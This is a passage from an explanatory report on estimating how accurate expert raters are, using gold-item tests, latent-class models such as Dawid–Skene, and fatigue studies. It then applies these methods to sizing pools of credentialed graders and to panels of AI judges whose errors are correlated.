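Suppose an employer tests applicants on ten items with known answers and passes anyone who gets at least eight right. A rater who is right 90 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance of passing, and one who is right 70 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance. If 40 percent of 1,000 applicants are the more accurate raters and the rest are the less accurate ones, 372 of the first group and 230 of the second will pass. Only 62 percent of those who pass will be the more accurate raters.

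| Test | 90% raters who pass | 70% raters who pass | Better raters among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, 8 to pass | 93% | 38% | 62% |
| 10 items, 9 to pass | 74% | 15% | 77% |
| 40 items, 33 to pass | 96% | 6% | 92% |

Raising the pass mark to nine keeps out more weak raters but rejects a quarter of the good ones. A longer test keeps out more weak raters and rejects fewer good ones. The employer can get part of this benefit with less testing by giving a second set of ten items only to those who passed the first. If the pass mark is eight each time, good raters make up 80 percent of those who pass both sets.

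Failing a short test can be just as uninformative. In *Final 2007 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* (2008), 96 percent of 12,460 people passed the ten-slide test at the first attempt, and 96 percent of the 434 who took a second test passed it. If mainly weak readers had failed the first test, the pass rate on the second should have been lower. In 2005, pathologists who worked without a cytotechnologist, a specialist who screens slides, passed 67 percent of first tests and 66 percent of retests, according to *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results*.

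Bad luck explains much of this pattern, though probably not all of it. People who failed may have studied before the retest, and some never took it. The scoring made luck more important, because anyone who missed a single severe abnormality failed.

In the same results, pathologists working without a cytotechnologist have passed less often than the other readers in every year since 2016. In 2025 their pass rate was 84 percent, compared with 97 percent for each of the other two groups. A ten-item test can establish such a difference between groups when hundreds of people take it, even though it can't show which of them are weak.

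### Adjusting scores and retesting

As with the top forecasters, whoever scores highest on a short test was probably lucky as well as good. A fairer estimate moves each score towards the group average:

adjusted score = group average + w × (score − group average)

w = real variance / (real variance + luck variance)

In Elmore's breast biopsy study, pathologists averaged 75.3 percent on 60 slides. The estimated standard deviation was 5.7 points for real differences between pathologists and 5.6 points for luck, so w, the weight given to a pathologist's own score, is about 0.5. A pathologist who scored 90 percent would get an adjusted score of about 83. On a test of ten such slides, w would be only 0.15, and the same 90 percent would shrink to about 77.5.

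The adjusted score still has a margin of error. For the pathologist who scored 90 percent on 60 slides, the standard deviation is about 4 points, which leaves roughly a one in four chance that her underlying rate is below 80 percent. One more result could change the decision about people like her, so the employer should retest them, with fresh items, before anyone whose adjusted score is 15 points above the bar.

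How often to repeat the test depends on how quickly skill changes. The cytology associations argued for testing every five years instead of every year because they knew of no evidence that readers get worse within a year. A five-year interval is reasonable for people who do the same work every week, but less so for graders of AI output, whose material can change completely when a developer releases a new model. Test items also age. Pap slides fade and get scratched, so the associations wanted testing programmes to keep monitoring them and replace any that no longer met the standard. They also wanted the regulations to protect anyone who failed because of such a slide.

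### Estimating accuracy without answers

Two raters' agreement rate can't show which of them is more accurate, but the pairwise agreement rates among three raters can. Suppose three raters answer the same yes-or-no questions, make their errors independently, and are each as accurate on yes cases as on no cases. Each pair's agreement rate, a, then follows the earlier formula, 2a − 1 = m1 × m2, where each rater's m is (2 × accuracy) − 1.

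| Pair | Agreement | 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Raters 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two figures that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third leaves only rater 1's accuracy:

m1² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So m1 is 0.8, which means rater 1 is right 90 percent of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two raters, who are therefore right 80 and 70 percent of the time. This calculation doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers. However, the three raters would agree at the same rates if they were right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time, so the method has to assume that they do better than guessing.

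The agreement method also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 shared cases, the estimate for rater 1 has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and with 100 cases, about 15. Gold items would give the same precision with about a seventh as many cases, but the agreement method can use cases from real work.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for errors in patients' records. It allows any number of raters and answer categories, and it estimates each rater's error rates separately for each true answer. A rater who often misses atypia but seldom reports it wrongly therefore gets two different figures. The algorithm works as follows:

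1. Guess the true answer to each case, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate how common each true answer is and how often each rater gives each answer to cases of each type.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true answer for every case.
4. Return to step 2, counting each case in proportion to its probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

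For a yes-or-no question, the third step multiplies the share of cases that are truly yes by the probability that each rater would give their actual answer if the truth were yes. It does the same for no, then scales the two results to add up to 1. Suppose half of all cases are yes, and the 90 percent rater says yes while the 80 and 70 percent raters say no. Leaving out the one-half, which is the same on both sides, the products are 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.054, for yes and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.056, for no. The probability of yes is therefore 49 percent, even though two of the three raters said no.

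With the three raters' agreement rates from the table and the simplifying assumption of equal accuracy on yes and no cases, the estimates develop like this:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote taken as true | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| After one recalculation | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| Final estimate | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Measuring raters 2 and 3 against the majority vote overstates their accuracy because each of them helps to decide that vote. Later rounds correct this gradually, and Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure".

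### When the data are enough

An employer with only two experts can't use three-way agreement. Two raters have five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of positive cases. Their answers can form four patterns (both yes, both no, and two kinds of disagreement), but the shares of the four patterns must add up to 100 percent, so the data supply only three independent numbers. Hui and Walter (1980) found a way around this problem in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*.

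If the same two raters also judge a second group of cases, the data provide six numbers, and the only new unknown is the share of positives in that group. This is enough to estimate all six unknowns if three conditions hold. The two groups must have different shares of positive cases, each rater must have the same error rates in both groups, and the raters' errors must be independent among cases with the same true answer. As with three raters, the analyst must also rule out a mirror-image solution.

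Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of infections. Other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture and found miss rates of 3.0 and 3.3 percent. The match is encouraging, particularly since two skin tests seem likely to share some errors, but the comparison covers only missed cases, not false alarms.

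For experts, equal error rates in both groups may be the hardest condition to meet. Two pathologists could read slides from a screening programme and from a cancer hospital, where the share of cancers is certainly different. But the hospital's cancers may also be larger and easier to recognise, which would raise both pathologists' sensitivity there. Because six numbers exactly determine six unknowns, no data are left to check whether the conditions hold. The full Dawid–Skene model has the same weakness when three raters judge one group, with seven numbers for seven unknowns.

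### Allowing for difficult items

Dawid and Skene's model treats all cases with the same true answer as equally hard. An extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

A rater with an ability of 2 has a 95 percent chance of judging an item correctly if its easiness is 1.5 and a 60 percent chance if its easiness is 0.2. For a rater with an ability of 0.5, the chances are 68 and 52 percent. Under this model, even good raters are likely to disagree on hard items, so disagreement on those items lowers their estimated ability less than disagreement on easy ones.

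This handles items on which experts guess, but not items that mislead them. If most experts give the same wrong answer, the model will usually treat that answer as correct and the item as easy unless it has other information, because this fits their agreement as well as the truth does.

Both models also assume that every item has one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that this assumption conflicts with training an AI system to reproduce the range of people's answers. The assumption would also be a problem for the three psychiatrists described earlier, because the model would count a minority clinical standard as a high error rate.

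### When raters share mistakes

Shared mistakes can make these models rank raters in the wrong order. Suppose the same three raters have true accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent, but raters 2 and 3 trained together and picked up some of the same bad habits. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6 percent of cases. If both are wrong on 10 percent instead, their agreement with each other rises from 62 to 70 percent, while each one's agreement with rater 1 stays the same.

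| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Rater 2 | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| Rater 3 | 70% | 70% | 76% |

Four extra shared mistakes in every 100 cases are enough to make rater 2 look better than rater 1. An employer who kept only the top scorer would then dismiss rater 1, the best of the three. More data would not help, because the estimates would converge on the wrong values.

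A fourth rater whose errors are independent of the others' can expose the problem. Rater 1's accuracy comes out at 90 percent when calculated from raters 2 and 4 or from raters 3 and 4, but at 81 percent when calculated from raters 2 and 3. The discrepancy suggests that the problem lies with raters 2 and 3. But if the whole profession shares a mistake, every combination will give a similar wrong answer, and only outside evidence can reveal the mistake.

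Liu, Steyvers and Ihler asked 155 students to estimate the prices of 80 household products, and all the students tended to guess too low. Comparing the students with one another could show who guessed lower than the rest, but the researchers needed products with known prices to detect the shared error.

### Recent tests of the models

Latent-class models have beaten a majority vote in recent tests, but under conditions that suited the models. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters labelling 1,500 items. Five were right 85 to 97 percent of the time, five were right 58 to 72 percent of the time, and two did as badly as guessing or worse. With three, five or seven votes per item, the Dawid–Skene method recovered the true answers 6 to 7 percentage points more often than a majority vote.

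The gain fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when the simulation left out the two worst raters, which is probably closer to what an employer of licensed professionals could expect. The gain grew to about 9 to 11 points when raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, as many experts do. A simpler rule, which gave raters more weight whenever they agreed with the consensus, eventually gave the typical good rater and the typical mediocre one the same maximum weight. But the simulated raters all voted independently, so the test couldn't show how well the method works when raters make the same mistakes. An equally careful test on credentialed experts, with estimates checked against outcomes, would be far more useful.

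Other projects combine the model with gold items. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, a 2026 study, had only two raters, both AI classifiers, and used 400 human-labelled items to set the algorithm's starting values. Two raters and one group of cases aren't enough to determine the error rates, by Hui and Walter's count, so the estimates must rest partly on the human labels and partly on the model's built-in assumption that the classifiers are usually right.

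*VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that process sound and video, fixed the answers to its gold items and used the algorithm to estimate the rest. For most annotators, the algorithm started from their error rates on the gold items. The project's in-house experts had no gold-item results, so the researchers credited them in advance with the equivalent of 50 correct labels. That may have been sensible for colleagues they knew well, but an employer who did the same for everyone with a licence would be assuming the accuracy that the test is supposed to measure.

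### Choosing a method

| Method | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gold items only | Expert time spent on cases with known answers | Wrong gold answers, and raters who recognise the items |
| Latent-class model only | Several experts for each case | Shared mistakes, which can reverse the ranking |
| Both | A moderate number of gold items and some overlapping work | A wrong gold answer also distorts the estimates for other cases |

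If several experts already judge each case, a latent-class model requires almost no extra work. If one expert normally judges each case, having three judge it triples the work, and testing experts on cases with known answers may take less effort. For decisions about individual people, results on cases with known answers should count most, because only they can reveal a mistake that every expert makes.

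Combining gold items, whose answers are known, with a latent-class model works best when the model's assumptions hold. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler found that estimating accuracy from gold items and ordinary work together then requires fewer gold items than using gold items alone. When they deliberately used a wrong model, however, the combined method did worse than gold items alone, and it reached its best result only when almost half of all items were gold. An employer should therefore calculate both the combined and the gold-only estimates, and investigate anyone for whom they differ by more than chance would explain.

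The employer can make that investigation much cheaper by choosing which cases to check. In the example with shared mistakes, raters 2 and 3 agree with each other against rater 1 on 15 percent of cases. Under the model, rater 1 has about a 15 percent chance of being right on those cases, but the true figure is 60 percent. The employer could pick 12 of them at random and pay for a laboratory test of each, or for a thorough review by someone with different training. If rater 1 is right on five or more, the model is almost certainly wrong about her. Checking those 12 cases would cost less than a tenth as much as a 133-item test.

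## Allowing for fatigue, workload and time of day

A test with gold items measures how accurate an expert was while taking it. The same person may do worse in the tenth hour of a shift or after the hundredth case. Such lapses are a form of occasion noise, but if they occur at regular times, an employer can predict and plan around them.

Fatigue may reduce an expert's skill or only shift the threshold for saying yes. Many studies count how often people said yes at each hour, but that count alone can't distinguish these effects. The best-known of these studies is of parole hearings.

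### The parole-board dispute

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards, which heard cases in three sessions a day, separated by a snack break and lunch. According to the summary in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016), judges granted parole in about 65 percent of the first cases in a session and almost none of the last, and the rate returned to about 65 percent after each break. Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, who then refused parole because it was easier to leave things as they were.

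Comparing early and late decisions in a session is fair only if the order of the cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed that this condition was met after examining the original data and 227 further decisions and interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took lawyers into account, but Glöckner points out that they didn't report whether it was still as steep.

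Glöckner then showed that judges could produce much of the decline just by planning their breaks sensibly. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. He simulated a judge who decides every case correctly, grants parole in 36 percent of cases, and takes a break rather than start a case that would run past the hour. With five minutes left, this judge has time for 12 percent of the favourable cases and 46 percent of the unfavourable ones. The parole rate among the cases she can still hear is therefore:

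0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

In the simulation, the rate of favorable rulings falls from 36 to 13 percent over a session, even though the judge never tires. When she puts off a long case, it goes first in the next session, which raises the rate at the start of that session to about 45 percent. Danziger and colleagues also dropped the last 5 percent of cases in each session, and doing the same in the simulation made the decline steeper.

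Planned stopping may not explain the whole drop. The real sessions began at 65 percent, and the judges reportedly didn't know the details of the next case, so they may have had little idea how long it would take. Glöckner estimates that his account could explain 15 to 45 percentage points of the roughly 60-point drop. He also doubts that mental fatigue could explain the rest. The reported drop equals 1.96 standard deviations, while 23 laboratories that tried to reproduce the effect of mental depletion found an effect of 0.04. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, was also surprised by the size of the drop.

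Newer data show a smaller decline. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) reports on 804 more rulings from the same setting, in which the parole rate fell from 60 percent to around 30. Adjusting for lawyers didn't remove the decline. If judges had been putting off long cases until the next session, the first cases of a session should have been longer than the later ones, but case length barely changed with position. The decline also remained when the last cases of each session were left out. This is good evidence against planned stopping as the main cause, although two of the four authors worked on the original study and a confidentiality agreement prevents the team from sharing the data.

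A falling parole rate shows that judges became stricter, which could have made their decisions better. Meier and colleagues found that prisoners heard later were also more likely to return to prison, by about 1.1 percentage points for each later place in the order. They conclude that early release reduces reoffending. If they are right, many of the extra refusals were mistakes, at least where the aim was to prevent crime. But if prisoners heard later were riskier in ways the files don't show, they would have reoffended more anyway.

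### Radiologists late in the shift

Radiology offers better evidence on accuracy, because a second radiologist often rereads the scan. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten residents who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Diagnostic Imaging's *Night shift CT interpretation errors more common* reports on 32 fellows, radiologists in their final stage of training. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) covers 5.9 million scans that a company's radiologists read remotely for American hospitals.

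| Readers | Earlier or by day | Later or at night |
|---|---|---|
| Ten residents, 8,062 images | 1% | 2% in the last two hours |
| 32 fellows, 10,090 CT scans | 2% | 3% |
| Remote radiologists, common scans | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Remote radiologists, advanced scans | 0.15% | 0.23% |

The figures are rates of major errors or disagreements, and some rise by half or even double, but none rises by more than one percentage point. The low rates for the remote radiologists probably understate their errors, because an error is counted only if the hospital's own radiologist notices a problem. Zhou and colleagues also report a relative risk of 0.57 for common scans read by day, which is hard to reconcile with nearly equal raw rates, so their result for advanced scans is more trustworthy. They recommend reading advanced scans during the day where possible.

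The fellows' error rate was 2.5 percent in the first half of the night and 3.7 percent in the second, so time on shift or lack of sleep probably mattered. But night work isn't always worse than day work. At the hospital in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, supervisors corrected emergency reports slightly less often at night than by day, though the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists there wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and had 24 hours of rest before each night shift.

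### Do busy shifts cause errors?

*Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* covers 2.9 million examinations by remote radiologists, with 4,294 major errors. Shifts averaged 68 examinations overall, but shifts with a major error averaged 119. This looks like strong evidence that a heavy workload harms accuracy. However, a shift with twice as many examinations has about twice as many chances to contain an error, even if the radiologist is equally accurate throughout. If every examination carried the same small risk, then:

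average volume of shifts with an error = average volume + variance of volume / average volume

The standard deviation of the volume was 60.2, so the formula gives 67.6 + 60.2²/67.6, or about 121. The actual figure was 119, about what we would expect if workload had no effect on accuracy.

The same applies to most of the gap in *Impact shift volume neuroradiology diagnostic errors large tertiary academic center*. Specialists in brain and spine imaging read 34 scans on shifts without a recorded error and 47 on shifts with one, where the formula predicts about 44. Radiology Business reports that residents had nearly three times the odds of a miss on busier shifts. That would be much stronger evidence if the odds are per scan, but it has the same flaw if they are per shift.

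The timing of the errors is stronger evidence that accuracy fell during the shift. In the study of 2.9 million examinations, errors occurred an average of nine hours into the shift and were most common between the tenth and twelfth hours. If errors were spread evenly over a 12-hour shift, the average would be six hours. But we can't be sure that accuracy fell without knowing how many examinations the radiologists read in each hour.

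### Fractures by day and by night

Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2024), in *Correction*, report that sensitivity in a Finnish study of 1,006 X-rays was 89 percent between 8 am and 4 pm and 84 percent in the evening and at night. Many other things also changed with the time of day. Their original article swapped sensitivity and specificity because the software had treated "no fracture" as the disease.

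Specialists read 65 percent of the daytime X-rays and 39 percent of the later ones, and residents read the rest. This change in readers doesn't explain the lower sensitivity, because sensitivity fell within both groups, from 89 to 85 percent for specialists and from 91 to 83 percent for residents. If the readers had merely become more reluctant to report a fracture, specificity should have risen, but it was almost unchanged (92 and 91 percent).

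Harder cases are another possible explanation. According to *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection*, subtle findings were most common between 3 and 4 pm, followed by 5 to 6 pm and 9 to 10 pm. Huhtanen and colleagues cite the 18 percent of missed diagnoses that occurred between 3 and 5 pm as a sign of fatigue, but subtle fractures may account for some of them. The whole difference between day and night may also be due to chance. With about 180 abnormal X-rays by day and 230 later, the data are compatible with performance at night being anywhere from 2 percentage points better to 12 points worse.

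### Changes in how often experts say yes

Like the parole research, other medical studies record decisions without checking whether they were correct. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites a finding that doctors become more likely to prescribe antibiotics as a shift goes on. The usual explanation is that a prescription satisfies the patient and keeps the visit short. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics unnecessarily, so the extra prescriptions may well be errors, but patients who come late in the day may be sicker.

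Radiology Business' *‘Hungry judge effect’* reports on more than 35,000 prostate scans read by 26 radiologists, who gave suspicious scores slightly more often later in the day. Without biopsy results for each hour, nobody can tell whether the radiologists found more cancers, raised more false alarms, or both.

Financial forecasts can be checked against actual results. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Part of this decline could reflect haste rather than fatigue, because analysts may rush on days when many companies report their results.

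### The Swedish telephone nurses

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most careful tests of decision fatigue. It covers nurses who answer calls to a Swedish medical advice line and rate how urgently each caller needs care. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data, so they could not search it for a pattern that looked like fatigue.

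On weekday afternoons, nurses near the end of a morning shift (on average, 6.5 hours and 26 calls in) worked alongside nurses who had just started (0.6 hours and 4 calls in). Both groups took calls from the same queue in nearly random order, so differences between callers can't explain a difference in ratings. Andersson and colleagues expected tired nurses to choose higher urgency, as the safe option, and to rely more on the rating they most often gave that type of complaint.

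Across 9,648 calls, the tired nurses' urgency ratings were higher by only 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range from zero to 0.10. Their use of habitual ratings hardly differed either. The differences between calls before and after breaks were small and in the opposite direction from the prediction. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

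A simpler analysis of the same service would have suggested the opposite, because nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of calls around 8 am and 19.3 percent around 6 pm. Andersson and colleagues think the rate differs because different people call at different hours, for instance once local clinics have closed. Many earlier studies measured fatigue by time of day, so they could have mistaken a change in cases for an effect of fatigue.

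Nobody checked whether the nurses' ratings were correct, so tired nurses could have made more errors in both directions without changing the average. The nurses also used software that guided them through the symptoms, and their shifts usually lasted six to eight hours. The study therefore doesn't rule out a decline in accuracy after ten hours of reading scans.

### Fatigue compared with differences between people

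Differences between nurses accounted for 5.6 percent of the variation in urgency ratings on those afternoons. A typical nurse therefore differed from the average nurse by about 0.24 standard deviations (the square root of 0.056), nearly five times the effect of working most of a shift.

The comparison for accuracy is rougher but gives a similar result. Sensitivity in the Finnish study was 5 points lower in the evening and at night, while radiologists at the 10th and 90th percentiles for reading mammograms differed by 22 points. An employer will usually gain more from choosing better experts than from changing their hours.

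Fatigue could still affect a few fellows much more than the average fellow. About 22 of the 32 made more errors at night, but each read only about 315 scans and made perhaps eight errors in total, which is too few to tell which fellows should avoid night work.

### Monitoring people who grade AI output

There is very little evidence on long sessions of grading AI output. The closest comparison in this field is code review. In one experiment, reviewers found one planted bug less often when it was in the last file they opened, but they did a short review rather than a day's work. Developers can't safely use a time limit from radiology, because a grader who spends an hour comparing two reports works very differently from someone who reads 20 scans an hour.

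Developers can measure the decline themselves by spreading gold items across the session. Each item should appear early for some graders and late for others, so that a few hard items can't make the last hour look bad. Developers should then plot sensitivity and specificity separately for each hour. These invented figures show why both are needed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likely explanation |
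|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours | 90% | 90% | |
| Last two hours, case A | 82% | 84% | Less accurate |
| Last two hours, case B | 82% | 95% | Equally skilled but slower to flag a problem |

In case A, the graders need shorter sessions or more rest. In case B, a reminder of the standard might be enough.

Detecting a small decline takes many answers. A developer needs about 680 gold answers from early in the session and another 680 from late in it to have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 percent. One grader can't supply that many, but 50 graders could in seven sessions if each answered two gold items in the first two hours and two in the last two.

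The graph should include only people who worked the whole session. Suppose half the graders are right 90 percent of the time and stop after four hours, while the other half are right 80 percent of the time and continue. Average accuracy will fall from 85 to 80 percent even though nobody got tired. Glöckner suspected the same kind of error in the parole data, because the cases left at the end of a session might no longer have been a fair sample.

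Hours on the platform can understate fatigue. A physician who logs on after a ten-hour hospital shift may already be exhausted in her first hour of grading, so developers should ask how long people have been working that day.

Before capping sessions, a developer should confirm the decline on new data. If true accuracy is 90 percent all day and each of eight hours has 100 gold answers, the worst hour will typically score about 86 percent by chance. A cap also helps only if whoever does the remaining work is more accurate than the tired grader. If a grader falls from 92 to 88 percent after six hours, handing her last cases to a fresh colleague who is right 85 percent of the time would lower accuracy. Letting her finish them the next morning would only delay the results.

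Where longer sessions are unavoidable, the employer should lower each expert's test score to account for them. If an expert judges the same number of cases each hour and is right 90 percent of the time for the first six hours and 85 percent for the last two, her average for the day is 88.75 percent. This small correction matters mainly for experts close to the required score.

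## Calculating the reliable pool from a headcount

An employer who knows how many people hold a credential can estimate the reliable pool by reducing that number one step at a time. In this example, a developer needs pathologists who can grade AI answers about lymphoma correctly at least 85 percent of the time. The inputs are illustrative.

| Step | Illustrative input | What remains |
|---|---|---|
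| 1. Headcount | Licensed pathologists | 10,000 people |
| 2. Share in the right subfield | 20% regularly diagnose lymphoma | 2,000 people |
| 3. Share of those above the accuracy bar | 24% are right at least 85% of the time | 475 people |
| 4. Loss from working conditions | Everyone is 2 points less accurate at work | 317 people |
| 5. Judges needed per case | 3 | 105 panels |

The third step assumes that accuracy follows a bell curve with an average of 80 percent and a standard deviation of 7 points. Both figures are slightly higher than the earlier estimates from Elmore's breast biopsy study.

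In the fourth step, the developer should lower everyone's accuracy and apply the bar again. A two-point loss removes a third of the 475 people, because most people who clear a high bar clear it narrowly. Reducing the headcount by 2 percent instead would leave 465, which is far too many.

The number of judges per case depends on how accurate the final answer must be. The 317 people would be right about 89 percent of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 96 percent of the time. The developer can get the same answers with fewer judgments by calling the third judge only when the first two disagree, which would happen in about 20 percent of cases. Each case would then take 2.2 judgments on average instead of 3, so the same people could cover over a third more cases.

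Patwardhan and colleagues found that an expert took 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work for GDPval, at a cost of about $86 in median wages. At that speed, 317 people working eight-hour days could finish about 630 cases a day. Few practising pathologists would grade full time, so the real figure would be much lower.

### How much the bar matters

With the same bell curve, small changes in the bar have large effects on the pool.

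| Accuracy bar | Share who clear it | People out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 76% | 1,525 |
| 80% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 85% | 24% | 475 |
| 90% | 8% | 153 |
| 95% | 2% | 32 |

Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 percent excludes about 85 percent of the people who met the lower one. A developer should therefore work out how serious an error would be before choosing a round number like 90.

The spread matters as much as the average. If the standard deviation were 4 points instead of 7, about 11 percent of people would clear 85 percent and fewer than 1 percent would clear 90. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the shares would be 31 and 16 percent. When the threshold is above the average, a wider spread means more people clear it, but an employer benefits only if it can identify them.

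The last two rows of the table are the least trustworthy. Real accuracies can't exceed 100 percent, so they don't follow a bell curve exactly, and the difference matters most at the extremes. An employer that requires 95 percent accuracy should test people and count how many reach it.

### Filters that overlap

Multiplying the shares gives the right answer only if the employer measures each one among the people who remain after the previous step. Suppose a survey finds that 20 percent of all pathologists specialise in lymphoma and that 24 percent of all pathologists meet the standard. Multiplying these gives 480 people out of 10,000. But specialists are probably more accurate than their colleagues on lymphoma cases. If half of the specialists meet the standard, the pool is 1,000 people, more than twice as many.

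The two percentages alone don't determine the size of the reliable pool, which could be from zero, if no specialist meets the standard, to 2,000, if all do. The only way to find out is to test specialists separately.

Exam scores and accuracy are also correlated. In the earlier screening example, 20 percent of applicants were reliable and the employer kept the top quarter by exam score. With a correlation of 0.3 between scores and accuracy, 8 percent of applicants would be both reliable and high-scoring, compared with the 5 percent obtained by multiplying the two shares.

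Multiplying the share of specialists who are reliable by the share who are willing can also overestimate the pool. The most accurate specialists may have the busiest clinics and the least interest in outside work. If so, an employer will find fewer reliable specialists than expected.

### Weighting people by what they add

A headcount with a cutoff of, say, 85 percent accuracy includes someone who is right 86 percent of the time and excludes someone who is right 84 percent of the time. This makes sense if one person decides each case, but if several people judge each case, weaker judges can also contribute. The majority vote of nine people who are each right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors, is right 90 percent of the time.

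A simple formula gives the rate of exchange. Count a right vote as +1 and a wrong vote as −1. For a person with accuracy p, the average vote is m = 2p − 1, and the variance of the vote is 1 − m². A majority is right more often when the average is large compared with the random variation, so a person's value to a panel is roughly:

value = m² / (1 − m²)

A 90 percent judge has a value of 0.64/0.36, or 1.78. A 70 percent judge has a value of 0.16/0.84, or 0.19, so nine of them total 1.71. Dividing each person's value by 1.78 converts it to an equivalent number of 90 percent judges, as in this invented pool of 100 people.

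| Accuracy | People | Value of each | Value of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 80% | 40 | 0.32 | 13 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.11 | 5 |

Counting only the judges who score at least 85 percent gives a pool of 10. Adding up the judges' value instead gives 28, and the judges who score 80 percent contribute more to that total than those who score 90 percent.

When panel members differ in accuracy, Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, recommend a majority vote weighted by each person's reliability. If errors are independent and yes and no are equally likely to be correct, the best weight is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the judge's probability of being right. This gives a 90 percent judge a weight of 2.20 and a 70 percent judge a weight of 0.85, so the better judge should outvote two of the weaker ones but not three. Bang and Frith warn that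 groups often judge reliability by rank, seniority or confidence, so the weights should come from test results.

### When judges share errors

These values all assume that judges' errors are independent. Two 70 percent judges with independent errors are both wrong on 9 percent of cases. If they are both wrong on 13.2 percent instead, their errors have a correlation of 0.2. When every pair on a panel of k judges has an error correlation of r, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

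k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula resembles Spearman-Brown, but here the correlation is between errors, so a higher value makes the panel worse.

| Judges on the panel | Worth at r = 0 | Worth at r = 0.2 | Worth at r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of 0.2 between judges, no panel, however large, would be more accurate than five independent judges. Nine judges who are each right 70 percent of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if they were independent. Adding more judges would never raise this above about 84 percent. The accuracy of a majority of three lymphoma graders would fall from 96 to about 93 percent.

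This would lower the value of the pool of 100 from 28 to about 16. No number of 70 percent judges could replace a 90 percent judge, so the 5 they contributed comes off the total. It would take about seven 80 percent judges instead of three to match one 90 percent judge, which cuts the 80 percent judges' contribution from 13 to 6. But the limit applies only to people judging the same case, so a larger pool can still judge more cases.

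Most recent measurements of these correlations come from panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers decide how pairs of sentences were related, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 percent.

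Some of those shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the correlation was higher (0.44) on a different set of questions that had definite answers. Weighting each model by its accuracy raised the panel's score only to 72.2 percent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

Other AI panels have given similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 were worth 3.5 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and instructions were worth 2.6, and errors correlated more within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34). That panel still did better than any of its members, so a panel with a low effective number can still be useful.

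Human judges may share fewer errors. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same sentences were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. He used only the overall share of people who gave each answer, so his estimate can't show whether particular people made the same mistakes. Credentialed experts who learned from the same textbooks could have a much higher correlation, and testing them on gold items would show whether they do.

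### Selecting people, adding judges or routing cases

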